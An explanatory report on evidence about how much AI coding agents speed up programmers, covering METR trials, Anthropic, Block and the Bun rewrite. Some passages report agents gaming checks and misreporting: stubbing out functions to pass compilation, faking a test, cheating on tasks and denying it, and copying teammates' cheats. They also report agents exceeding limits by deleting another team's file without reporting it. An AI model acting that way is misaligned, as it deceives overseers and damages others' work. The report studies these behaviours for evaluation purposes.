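On Block's second-quarter earnings call, an analyst asked Dorsey for proof that the reorganisation was on track. Dorsey said the biggest proof was how quickly Block was shipping, and gave the example of Buzz, which a very small team had built. Buzz is a substantial product, and the team uses it for its own work. But it was a new program, and agents had handled that kind of project well even before December 2025. Square's 130 features are a better test of whether small teams can safely change software that millions of people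 already use to move their money.

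## How much faster agents make programmers

Block has no comparable group of engineers who worked without agents, so no one can tell from Square's threefold rise in features how much faster agents made the company's engineers. Researchers outside Block have tried to compare work done with and without agents, and their estimates range from a slowdown in early 2025 to gains of two or three times at an AI company in 2026. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the models, the code and what researchers counted as output.

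### The trial that measured a slowdown

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran the best-known trial between February and June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 open-source developers with an average of five years' experience on their own projects. They worked on 246 real tasks from those projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

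The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, was 2% to 39%, so a slowdown was likely but its size was uncertain. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the trial that might explain the slowdown, including the projects' size and quality standards and the developers' experience with AI tools. Familiarity with the code probably mattered. Someone who has maintained a program for five years often knows which file contains the bug, so an agent's search saves little time. Writing the instruction and correcting the answer still take as long. In the split-bill example, the engineer who wrote the original charging code would have known immediately which card had paid the extra cent.

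The trial is good evidence about skilled people working on familiar code with early-2025 tools, but weak evidence about Block in 2026, because it used models from before the improvement that Jennings dated to December 2025. The gap between how fast people felt they worked and their measured speed is more likely to have lasted, since it comes from how people judge their own work.

### Why METR struggled to repeat the trial

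METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and published the results on 24 February 2026, two days before Block announced its cuts. METR (2026) collected data from 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. As before, the developers worked on their own projects, and METR randomized whether they could use AI. By then, agents such as Claude Code and Codex were in wider use.

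The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both results suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include a small slowdown.

METR considered the data unreliable, mainly because the people who expected the most from AI were the least willing to take part. A growing share of developers refused to do half their work without AI. One participant compared working without it to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others.

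Of the developers who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others. AI would cut the total from 100 hours to 75, a saving of 25%. If the developer held back three of the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial would include only the other seven. AI would cut the total for those from 70 hours to 60, so the measured saving would be 14%.

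Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do by hand, and one finished none of them. Agents also made it harder to measure how long a task took. A developer might start an agent on one bug, work on something else while it ran, and then have to decide how much of that time to record for the bug.

METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than they had been a year earlier, and that its estimates were probably too low. It called the trial very weak evidence of how much their speed had increased. The developers' reluctance to give up AI suggests that they found it valuable, but the 2025 trial showed that people can be wrong about whether a tool saves them time.

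### Trials inside large companies

Trials at large companies produced more consistent gains, although they tested older tools. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), 96 Google engineers did the same complex task, some with three of Google's AI features. AI cut the time by about 21%, though the confidence interval was wide. Engineers who spent more of their day on code were faster with AI.

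The largest set of trials covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises them as showing an average gain of 26%, mostly among junior developers. Senior developers who knew their code well had little or no measurable gain, which fits METR's 2025 result. *One Developer Is All You Need* also reports an earlier experiment in which developers using GitHub Copilot, then mainly an autocomplete tool, wrote a small JavaScript web server 55.8% faster. The server was a new program, so there was no older code to break.

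Results also varied between companies. Access to Copilot raised weekly pull requests by 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft but by only 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). A company considering these tools therefore can't assume it will gain as much as another company did.

The trials report their results in different units, so the table converts them to the amount of work done in the same time, where 1 means that AI made no difference. For example, a task that takes 19% longer with AI gives 1/1.19, or 0.84.

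| Trial | Programmers and code | AI tools | Work done in the same time, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | 16 experienced developers, own projects | Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| METR, returning developers | 10 from the first trial, own projects | Tools of late 2025, including agents | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| METR, new developers | 47, more varied projects | Tools of late 2025, including agents | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |
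| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers, one set task | Google's own tools, summer 2024 | About 1.27, with a wide range |
| Trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company | 4,867 developers, everyday work | AI coding assistants | 1.26 on average, less for senior developers |

None of the trials in the table found an average gain anywhere near a doubling. But all of them used models from 2025 or earlier, and METR's second trial probably missed many of the people and tasks with the largest gains.

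It isn't clear that junior developers still benefit most. Autocomplete gives a beginner code that a senior colleague could already write from memory. Agents probably help experienced developers more, because an agent writes far more at once and someone has to notice when it is wrong, as Luu did with the faked test.

### Faster work and more valuable work

To avoid asking people to give up AI, METR also tried methods that depend more on judgement. In one case, METR (2026) analysed 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time the staff actually spent. The staff appeared to work about 1.5 to 13 times as fast with AI.

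Those figures cover only tasks for which people chose to use an agent, and they depend on a model's guess about work that nobody did by hand. Some of the tasks may not have been worth doing by hand. An engineer who spends one hour with an agent on a chart that would otherwise have taken six has worked six times as fast. But if the chart is worth no more to the project than an hour of ordinary work, the project has gained nothing from the speedup.

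METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, between February and April 2026, and asked separately about the speed and value of their work. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave median answers between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR had expected a gap like this, because people take on less important tasks when those tasks become faster to do.

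Even the value figures may be too high. Looking back, the median respondent thought AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025. METR was running a trial at that time in which developers were slower with AI. The trial and the survey covered different people doing different work, so the comparison isn't conclusive. But METR's own staff, who know about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

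METR also examined seven respondents who reported gains in value of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see public results from only two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Jennings's multiples of 10 to 100 deserve similar caution, at least as claims about the value of a person's whole job.

Published studies are hard to combine because they measure different things. A study that counts lines of code and one that times a set task can reach very different results even if both are accurate. Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed research on AI coding assistants in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* and counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, of which a typical study used five. They concluded that assistants can help but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for every setting.

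### From faster coding to faster delivery

A programmer can write code much faster and still deliver software only a little sooner. Suppose coding is a share *s* of the work on a feature, and agents make it *k* times faster. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, coding now takes *s*/*k*, and everything else still takes 1 − *s*. The whole job therefore becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

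If coding takes 40% of the time a job requires and becomes five times faster, the job takes 0.6 + 0.4/5, or 0.68, of the original time, which makes it 1.47 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the other 60% would remain, so the job could be at most 1/0.6, or 1.67, times faster. This formula is called Amdahl's law, and computer scientists use it to calculate how much a program speeds up when only part of it runs faster.

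METR's highest estimate looks less extraordinary under this formula. Someone who becomes 13 times faster at tasks that used to fill 30% of the week, and no faster at anything else, finishes the whole week's work only 1.38 times faster.

It also helps explain why customers didn't get features any sooner in 2025, even though about 90% of Block's engineers used AI. Most of those engineers were using autocomplete and chat, so *k* was probably small. The value of *s* was small too, because the time between starting a feature and releasing it includes a lot of waiting.

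Suppose a change takes four hours of coding, six hours of other work, and 30 hours of waiting for answers, tests and reviewers. Coding is 40% of the labour but only 10% of the 40 hours until release. If agents make coding five times faster, the labour falls from 10 hours to 6.8, which engineers would notice, but the time until release falls only from 40 hours to 36.8. If engineers use the time they save to open more pull requests, and the wait for review grows by 3.2 hours, customers get the change no sooner than before.

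The engineers in this example can correctly report that they save time while a chief executive correctly sees no faster releases. To release features sooner, the company has to shorten the waiting and the other work.

Agents can therefore make a much larger difference when they also plan, test and review. The next table assumes, for illustration, that coding takes 40% of the time, testing and review 30%, planning 20% and everything else 10%.

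| What agents speed up | Gain for the whole job | Limit if those parts took no time |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, 5 times | 1.47 times | 1.67 times |
| Coding, 50 times | 1.64 times | 1.67 times |
| Coding, 5 times; testing and review, twice | 1.89 times | 3.33 times |
| Coding, 5 times; testing, review and planning, twice | 2.33 times | 10 times |

Once coding is five times faster, making it another ten times faster raises the overall speedup only from 1.47 times to 1.64 times. Doubling the speed of testing and review does more. Builderbot's automatic reviews could therefore speed Block up more than a better code-writing model would, provided they don't miss faults that a person would have caught.

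For one of Jennings's squads of three to replace 14 people, each member would have to get 4.7 times as much done. If coding again makes up 40% of the work and becomes five times faster, everything else would have to become about 4.5 times faster. That is possible only if agents or the reorganisation speed up almost the whole job.

Faster delivery may still bring customers little benefit. According to *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), Demirer and colleagues followed developers' work from their use of AI tools to their projects and releases. They found more new applications on software marketplaces but no matching rise in total use. Presumably, many of the new programs had few users or drew users from older programs. A company releasing such programs would measure higher productivity but have little more to sell.

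### Anthropic's eightfold rise in code

Some of the largest reported increases come from Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the effect on their total output, assuming that researchers had spent about half their time coding before AI (Kwa, 2026). Kwa stressed that others at METR disagreed with the analysis.

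By the formula above, someone who spends half their time coding can at most double their output by coding faster. If every piece of work needed the same mix of code and other effort, the amount of code they wrote could also at most double. An eightfold rise therefore means that either the mix or the code itself has changed. Because code now takes less effort to write, researchers may be using it in place of other work, for example by running a quick experiment instead of debating an idea.

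Kwa allowed for this with a standard economic model in which code and other work can partly replace each other. If the other work stays the same, the simplest version multiplies output by the increase in code raised to the power of the share of time spent coding. With an eightfold increase and a share of one half, output rises to the square root of 8, or 2.83, times its original level. Other versions, including one in which AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code, mostly gave between 2.3 and 2.9 times.

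The eightfold figure may also include a lot of padding. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa took a rough middle value of 1.83, which reduces the eightfold rise to about 4.4 times and the gain in output to about 2 times. Researchers may also write barely useful code, or write code because doing so with agents is fun. Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5 times, not counting any help from AI outside coding.

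A reader of Kwa's note described a different limit in a comment, saying that their team could test more product ideas for less money but found good ones about as often as before. A payments company may face this problem more than an AI company, since it can't run a benchmark to find out whether shop owners want a feature.

In April 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its overall progress by well under a factor of two. This is compatible with the higher estimate because AI research needs computing power as well as people. Kwa cites a rule of thumb that if researchers produce 2.83 times as much, the company's progress speeds up by a factor of only 1.77.

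### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR then looked at the end result, how fast Anthropic's models improve. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the models were improving roughly twice as fast on tasks with clear answers as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR staff spent eleven weeks on the work, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

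METR's estimate is based largely on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that including recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

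METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen to 1.2 times its old level without AI, and AI would have multiplied it by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. Anthropic's staff were already using AI in the earlier period, so this figure covers only the effect of better tools and heavier use since then, and the total effect of AI is larger.

The assessment is the strongest sign that large amounts of AI-written code can lead to real results, because better models are what Anthropic is trying to produce. Outsiders can't fully check it, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It also doesn't measure how fast programmers work. AI may have helped people choose experiments or analyse results, and a shortage of computing power may have hidden some of the gain in their output.

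Anthropic is also close to a best case for agents. Its staff build the tools, can use models before their public release, and do much of their work on problems where an agent can try to improve a score. Block's engineers have better tools than most, but they have to consider old code, regulators and customers' money.

### Whether a better model gets more work done

Two studies from November 2026 tested the effect of giving a better model to programmers who already use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same script, which gives a language model extra training. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

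The other study, *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026), examined what happened when developers lost access to Fable 5. On 12 June 2026, three days after the model became available, a US export-control directive cut off access to it for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used test of coding ability. The study followed 297 of these users through their public pull requests and compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5.

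Losing the better model made no clear difference. The share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when the users had Fable 5, with an interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher. The users opened 5.0 pull requests a day during the ban and 5.2 after it.

That share was a poor test of the models because it had almost no room to rise. Most programmers were in effect accepting their own work. In a sample of about 2,000 pull requests, they had merged 95% themselves, usually within half an hour, and 90% had no approval from anyone else.

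Hua's count of merged pull requests per week is more informative because it has no fixed upper limit. Developers who moved to a newer Claude model at one of six upgrades during 2026 merged 2.4% more pull requests the following week than those who didn't switch, with an interval from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more. A large immediate jump looks unlikely. But one week is a short time to learn what a new model can do, and people may have used it for harder tasks without opening more pull requests.

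The delivery formula could also reconcile the two studies. If coding was originally 40% of the work and agents already do it five times faster, a model that doubles that speed raises the total gain from 1.47 to 1.56. This is only a 6% improvement, well within Hua's interval. METR's participants spent eight hours on a single problem with a clear score and had no colleagues to consult or customers to satisfy, so a better model could speed up almost everything they had to do.

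Hua's result is evidence against assuming, as Block's management partly did, that each new model will quickly let a company manage with fewer engineers. It isn't evidence that agents are useless, because neither study compares working with AI to working without it.

### The range of gains in late 2026

The evidence supports an estimate that an experienced programmer who regularly uses agents on existing code gets roughly 1.2 to 2 times as much useful work done. The low end is close to METR's estimate for its returning developers, which was probably too low even for late 2025. The high end is the largest of the three medians for value in METR's survey. People tend to overstate their gains, but models have improved since the spring. This range is a judgement from indirect evidence, and someone with good tests and well-organised code could do better.

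Agents can plausibly make programmers several times faster at writing small new programs, translating between programming languages and other tasks whose results a machine can check. An Anthropic researcher who codes half the time could plausibly produce about 2 to 2.5 times as much with agents. Programmers who know their code very well, or who spend most of the week on decisions and reviews, may gain much less. The gain for the non-profit team that Lee described could be almost anywhere in this range, because its manager measured it in pull requests.

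A company's output usually rises by less than its programmers feel theirs has, unless the company also speeds up the steps around coding. To maintain its output after cutting 40% of its engineers, a company needs each remaining engineer to produce 1.67 times as much. That is possible, but it lies in the upper half of the range for experienced programmers. Block has reported 2.5 times as many code changes per engineer since January. If its engineers used to spend half their time coding and each change is worth as much as before, output per engineer would be 1.58 times its earlier level under Kwa's simplest model, slightly less than a 40% cut requires. If they spent only 40% of their time coding, it would be 1.44 times.

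## What people still do when agents write the code

However fast agents write code, the rest of the job limits how much a programmer can finish. According to Lee's sources, people in February 2026 still had to decide how the parts of a program fit together, write detailed instructions, and check the result. In June, Narayanan and Kapoor drew up a similar list from engineers' accounts of their own work, adding the deep understanding of the code and the business that the other tasks require. Willison, who quoted the list, wrote that AI already helped him with deciding and checking, but that his value still depended on how well he understood the problems and the agents' solutions.

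Agents can therefore do part of each task. They do it best when they get quick feedback on whether their work is correct, as a large code rewrite in May 2026 showed.

### The port of Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version by hand in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves. If they forget, the program slowly uses up memory, and if they release the same memory twice, it may crash. Rust, another language, prevents many of these mistakes because its compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, rejects code that contains them.

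In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes having agents translate all 535,496 lines in 11 days. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes the agents he used, so he had reason to present them favorably. But he also describes what went wrong in enough detail to distinguish his work from theirs.

At the start, Sumner decided that the agents would translate the whole program at once, because a gradual change would need a lot of temporary code. He also decided that they would stay close to the original, so that his team could still maintain the result.

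Sumner then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of the program's data had to stay in memory and recorded the answers. Sumner read both documents and tried the method on three files before running the agents on all 1,448.

At the peak, 64 agents worked in four copies of the repository. For each task, one agent wrote the code, two reviewed it for faults, and one applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, without the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, a reviewer noticed that the new code would free memory that another part of the program still needed, then free it again.

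Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and changing their instructions. Two minutes into the full translation, agents sharing a copy of the repository began running commands that hid or discarded one another's work, so he banned those commands. Later, he asked the agents to make every part of the program compile. Some replaced the functions that caused errors with empty ones, which compile but do nothing, and wrote long comments to explain the workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem was gone a few hours later.

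The pull request added more than a million lines, too many for him to check by reading. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need 2,000 hours, about a working year. Instead, he compared samples of the old and new code, checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences, and relied on Bun's existing tests. On Linux alone, there were 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million individual checks, according to Bun. He merged the change only after every test had passed on every platform and he had confirmed by hand that the tests were really running.

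Even so, the port introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. In one, an agent had left a temporary value of 64 where the original code used 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects needed more. The code had still compiled and passed all the tests. The team says the new version also fixes 128 older bugs.

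The agents' work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, which would have cost about $630,000 at the median wage in Block's visa applications. But he wrote that Bun would never have spent a year on a rewrite, so the agents made the project possible and didn't replace three engineers.

### Why rewrites suit agents

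A rewrite starts with a program that already works. The existing code settles thousands of small questions about what the new version should do, and anyone can run both versions on the same input and compare the results. For Bun, half a million lines of Zig served as the instructions for the Rust version. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript rather than Zig and checked what the program did, so they worked on the Rust version unchanged. Most of the reviewing consisted of running the million checks in those tests.

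Most programming starts with a much less complete specification than the port of Bun had. If Square wants to let shops split refunds in a new way, developers can't check an older program to see what should happen to the leftover cent, and nobody has written the tests. The port is strong evidence of what agents can do once people have specified the work precisely, but weak evidence that agents can write the specification.

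The port also needed unusual skill. Willison called it an "extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", and Sumner knew the program better than anyone. Someone who didn't know what the functions were for might have been satisfied once they all compiled.

### Decisions that are slow to test

Agents can already make many technical decisions. During the Bun port, they worked out how to divide the program into about 100 parts with no circular dependencies. But Sumner had decided to divide it, and a compiler could confirm that the division worked.

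It often takes much longer to find out whether a design is good. A company may learn only after two years that storing refunds separately from charges makes every new payment method harder to add. This delay is a problem for people who train models as well as those who use them. Developers have improved coding agents largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. This method requires a quick and reliable way to recognise success.

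In November 2026, METR tested AI models on coding and optimisation tasks and on tasks that need judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models usually matched or beat skilled people on the coding and optimisation tasks. The models did worse on the judgement tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff didn't consider any of the models' designs for new tests of AI ability useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This evidence is indirect because neither task is software architecture, but a good architect also has to recognise a promising idea before anyone can test it.

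When nobody makes these decisions carefully, the problems tend to appear later. Bogdan Vasilescu, a computer science professor who helped lead studies of AI coding tools, told the New York Times that the tools greatly increased the amount of code people produced, "but that came at a cost". Metz (2026) explains in *A.I. Isn’t Coming for Every White-Collar Job. At Least Not Yet* that this cost is technical debt, meaning flaws in the code, including security holes, that somebody will have to deal with later. The article appeared in February, so the studies covered older tools. Better agents may write cleaner code, but they also let a team add to a poor design much faster.

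### Instructions and who writes them

Sumner asked his agents to make every part of the program compile, and they did so by replacing functions with empty ones. He hadn't told them that the functions should still work, which a colleague would have taken for granted. Much of writing instructions for agents is finding such gaps, and people often find them only when an agent does something they hadn't thought to rule out.

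A collection of complaints from users suggests that this is common. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 reports of agents misbehaving, mostly from public posts by programmers and other users. A language model sorted the reports into overlapping categories. The largest, with 43% of the reports, was overeagerness, in which an agent does more than the user wanted. Destructive actions appeared in 17% of the reports, and tampering with tests in only about 1%.

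The same model judged that 79% of users had suffered "no real damage" or a recoverable loss, while 3.4% of the reports described irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people rarely post about an agent that did as it was told, so the figures can't show how often agents go wrong. They do suggest that agents go wrong more often because of a misjudged limit than because of a deliberate-looking trick.

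Agents can help write their own instructions, as Claude did with Sumner's guide. They can also ask questions, search old discussions and read the rules that a team has stored in its repository. But they can't find a preference that nobody has written down or a decision that nobody has made, so someone at Square, for example, has to choose who gets the leftover cent.

Block lets anyone at the company ask Builderbot for a change, including people who don't program. A designer can fix the spacing on a screen, and a product manager can try out a new refund option, without waiting for an engineer. People who work closely with customers may write better instructions because they know what customers complain about. The designer can also judge the new spacing by looking at it.

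The refund option is harder. The product manager can see that the right amount appears on the screen, but may not know that some cards have already had a partial refund or that two requests can arrive at the same moment. If an engineer no longer writes the instruction, the pull request's reviewer is the first person who could notice the missing case. Letting more people submit code therefore takes some work away from programmers but gives them more to check.

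### Passing the tests is not enough

Most projects expect a code change to do more than pass the tests. METR reported in March 2026 that maintainers, who decide what goes into an open-source project, would have rejected about half of a set of agent-written fixes that had passed the automatic tests. A company that counted every passing fix as finished would have overestimated how much usable work those agents produced by about a factor of two. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments, so the share rejected is probably lower for today's agents.

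Test results can also overstate an agent's ability if it can look up the answers. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark, asks agents to fix bugs that programmers have already fixed in later versions of the same code. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that an agent can cheat by looking up the later version, and it would then pass without showing that it could fix a new bug.

Reviewing also takes more time as agents open more pull requests, and Block, like Sumner, turned to AI reviewers to keep up. AI reviewers catch many faults, but the 19 that got through at Bun had passed two of them and the tests. A reviewing agent may also make the same mistake as the agent that wrote the code, especially if both use the same model.

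### How often agents cheat

An agent can also pass a test without doing the work, a behaviour researchers call reward hacking. Luu's agent, for example, faked a bug to confirm its own answer. Gray Swan, an AI security company, measures how often this happens by giving agents ordinary tasks and counting the runs in which they cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives results for 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios.

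*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. It had freed the space, so a test that measured only free space would have passed it.

The models differ greatly. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

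| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

A team can evidently avoid most cheating by choosing its model carefully, but even a rate of 0.8% matters at a large company. If Builderbot's 1,500 merged changes a week involved cheating at that rate, 12 would be affected each week, and at 4.1% about 60 would be. The real numbers could be much higher or lower because they depend on the tasks, and Block's tests and reviewers would catch some of the cheating. But an engineer who has seen 100 changes in a row with no cheating may not check the next one very carefully.

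Asking an agent whether it cheated isn't a reliable check. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. Having a person or a second model look for cheating may not be enough either. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) considers both unreliable and instead builds shortcuts into coding tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. This works for a benchmark because its designer knows where the shortcuts are, but a company's own code has shortcuts that nobody has found yet.

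Cheating may be a bigger problem when agents work in groups. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of the agents cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate cheat successfully, 94% cheated too.

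After seeing an AI reviewer reject a teammate's attempt to cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% went on to cheat on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier work.

These results matter for how companies set up their agents. Block's Buzz keeps failed attempts in the same channel as the rest of the work. If agents also read that channel, they could copy a cheat that was rejected. Sumner's reviewing agents saw only the change they were reviewing, which may have protected them from this. Someone has to choose between giving agents more context and keeping bad examples away from them, and the better choice may differ by task.

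### METR's time horizon

The strongest evidence that people will have less to do comes from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, which is used as a measure of difficulty. An agent is usually much faster.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an agent's time horizon. METR pays professionals to do each task and records their times. It then runs the agent on the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success.

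*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. It reported a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow tenfold in a year, to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

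The trend in time horizons looks more certain than the 27-hour figure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tried different ways of handling uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people's speeds would change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, so some of the early growth in horizons was easier to achieve than it looked. This doesn't affect the recent growth, which involves much longer tasks.

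### Why half the time is not enough

A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails on half of the 27-hour tasks, and without checking nobody knows which half. It is more reliable on shorter tasks, but the reliable ones may be very short. In the usual form of METR's curve, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is:

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, a value chosen only for illustration, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 6.75 hours and 99% on tasks of about 16 minutes. METR doesn't publish horizons for 99% success because measuring them would take many more tasks, including very short ones.

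An agent that succeeds half the time can still save a lot of work if checking is quick. Suppose an engineer gives an agent a task that would take 27 hours by hand, checks the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result is wrong. The table shows how many hours the engineer spends on average, assuming the check catches every failure.

| Agent's success rate | Check takes 3 hours | Check takes 10 hours |
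|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.5 hours | 23.5 hours |
| 80% | 8.4 hours | 15.4 hours |
| 99% | 3.3 hours | 10.3 hours |

At 50%, the engineer works 1.6 times as fast if checking is quick, but the agent is barely worth using if checking is slow. At 99%, the engineer is much faster in both cases but spends almost all the remaining time on checking. Better agents therefore reduce total human work but make checking a larger share of it.

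The engineer could also stop checking. On average, this makes sense when the chance of failure times the extra harm from an unnoticed failure, measured in hours of work, is less than the time the check takes. With a three-hour check and a 99% success rate, the extra harm would have to be less than 300 hours of work. A faulty chart for an internal meeting is well below that limit. A fault that sends thousands of shop owners the wrong refunds is probably above it, so a payments company has reason to keep checking after other companies have stopped.

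METR reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running an agent again therefore helps with only some failures. But an engineer who learns which tasks an agent can be trusted with can leave it alone on those and check its work only on the others. This knowledge goes out of date with each new model.

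### Benchmarks and everyday work

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with complete instructions and automatic scoring. The people METR times are new to the task, like a contractor on the first day, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when it is scored automatically.

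Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this difference is enormous. He compares METR's trend for the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. Extending METR's trend to September 2026 with the help of another index gives 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

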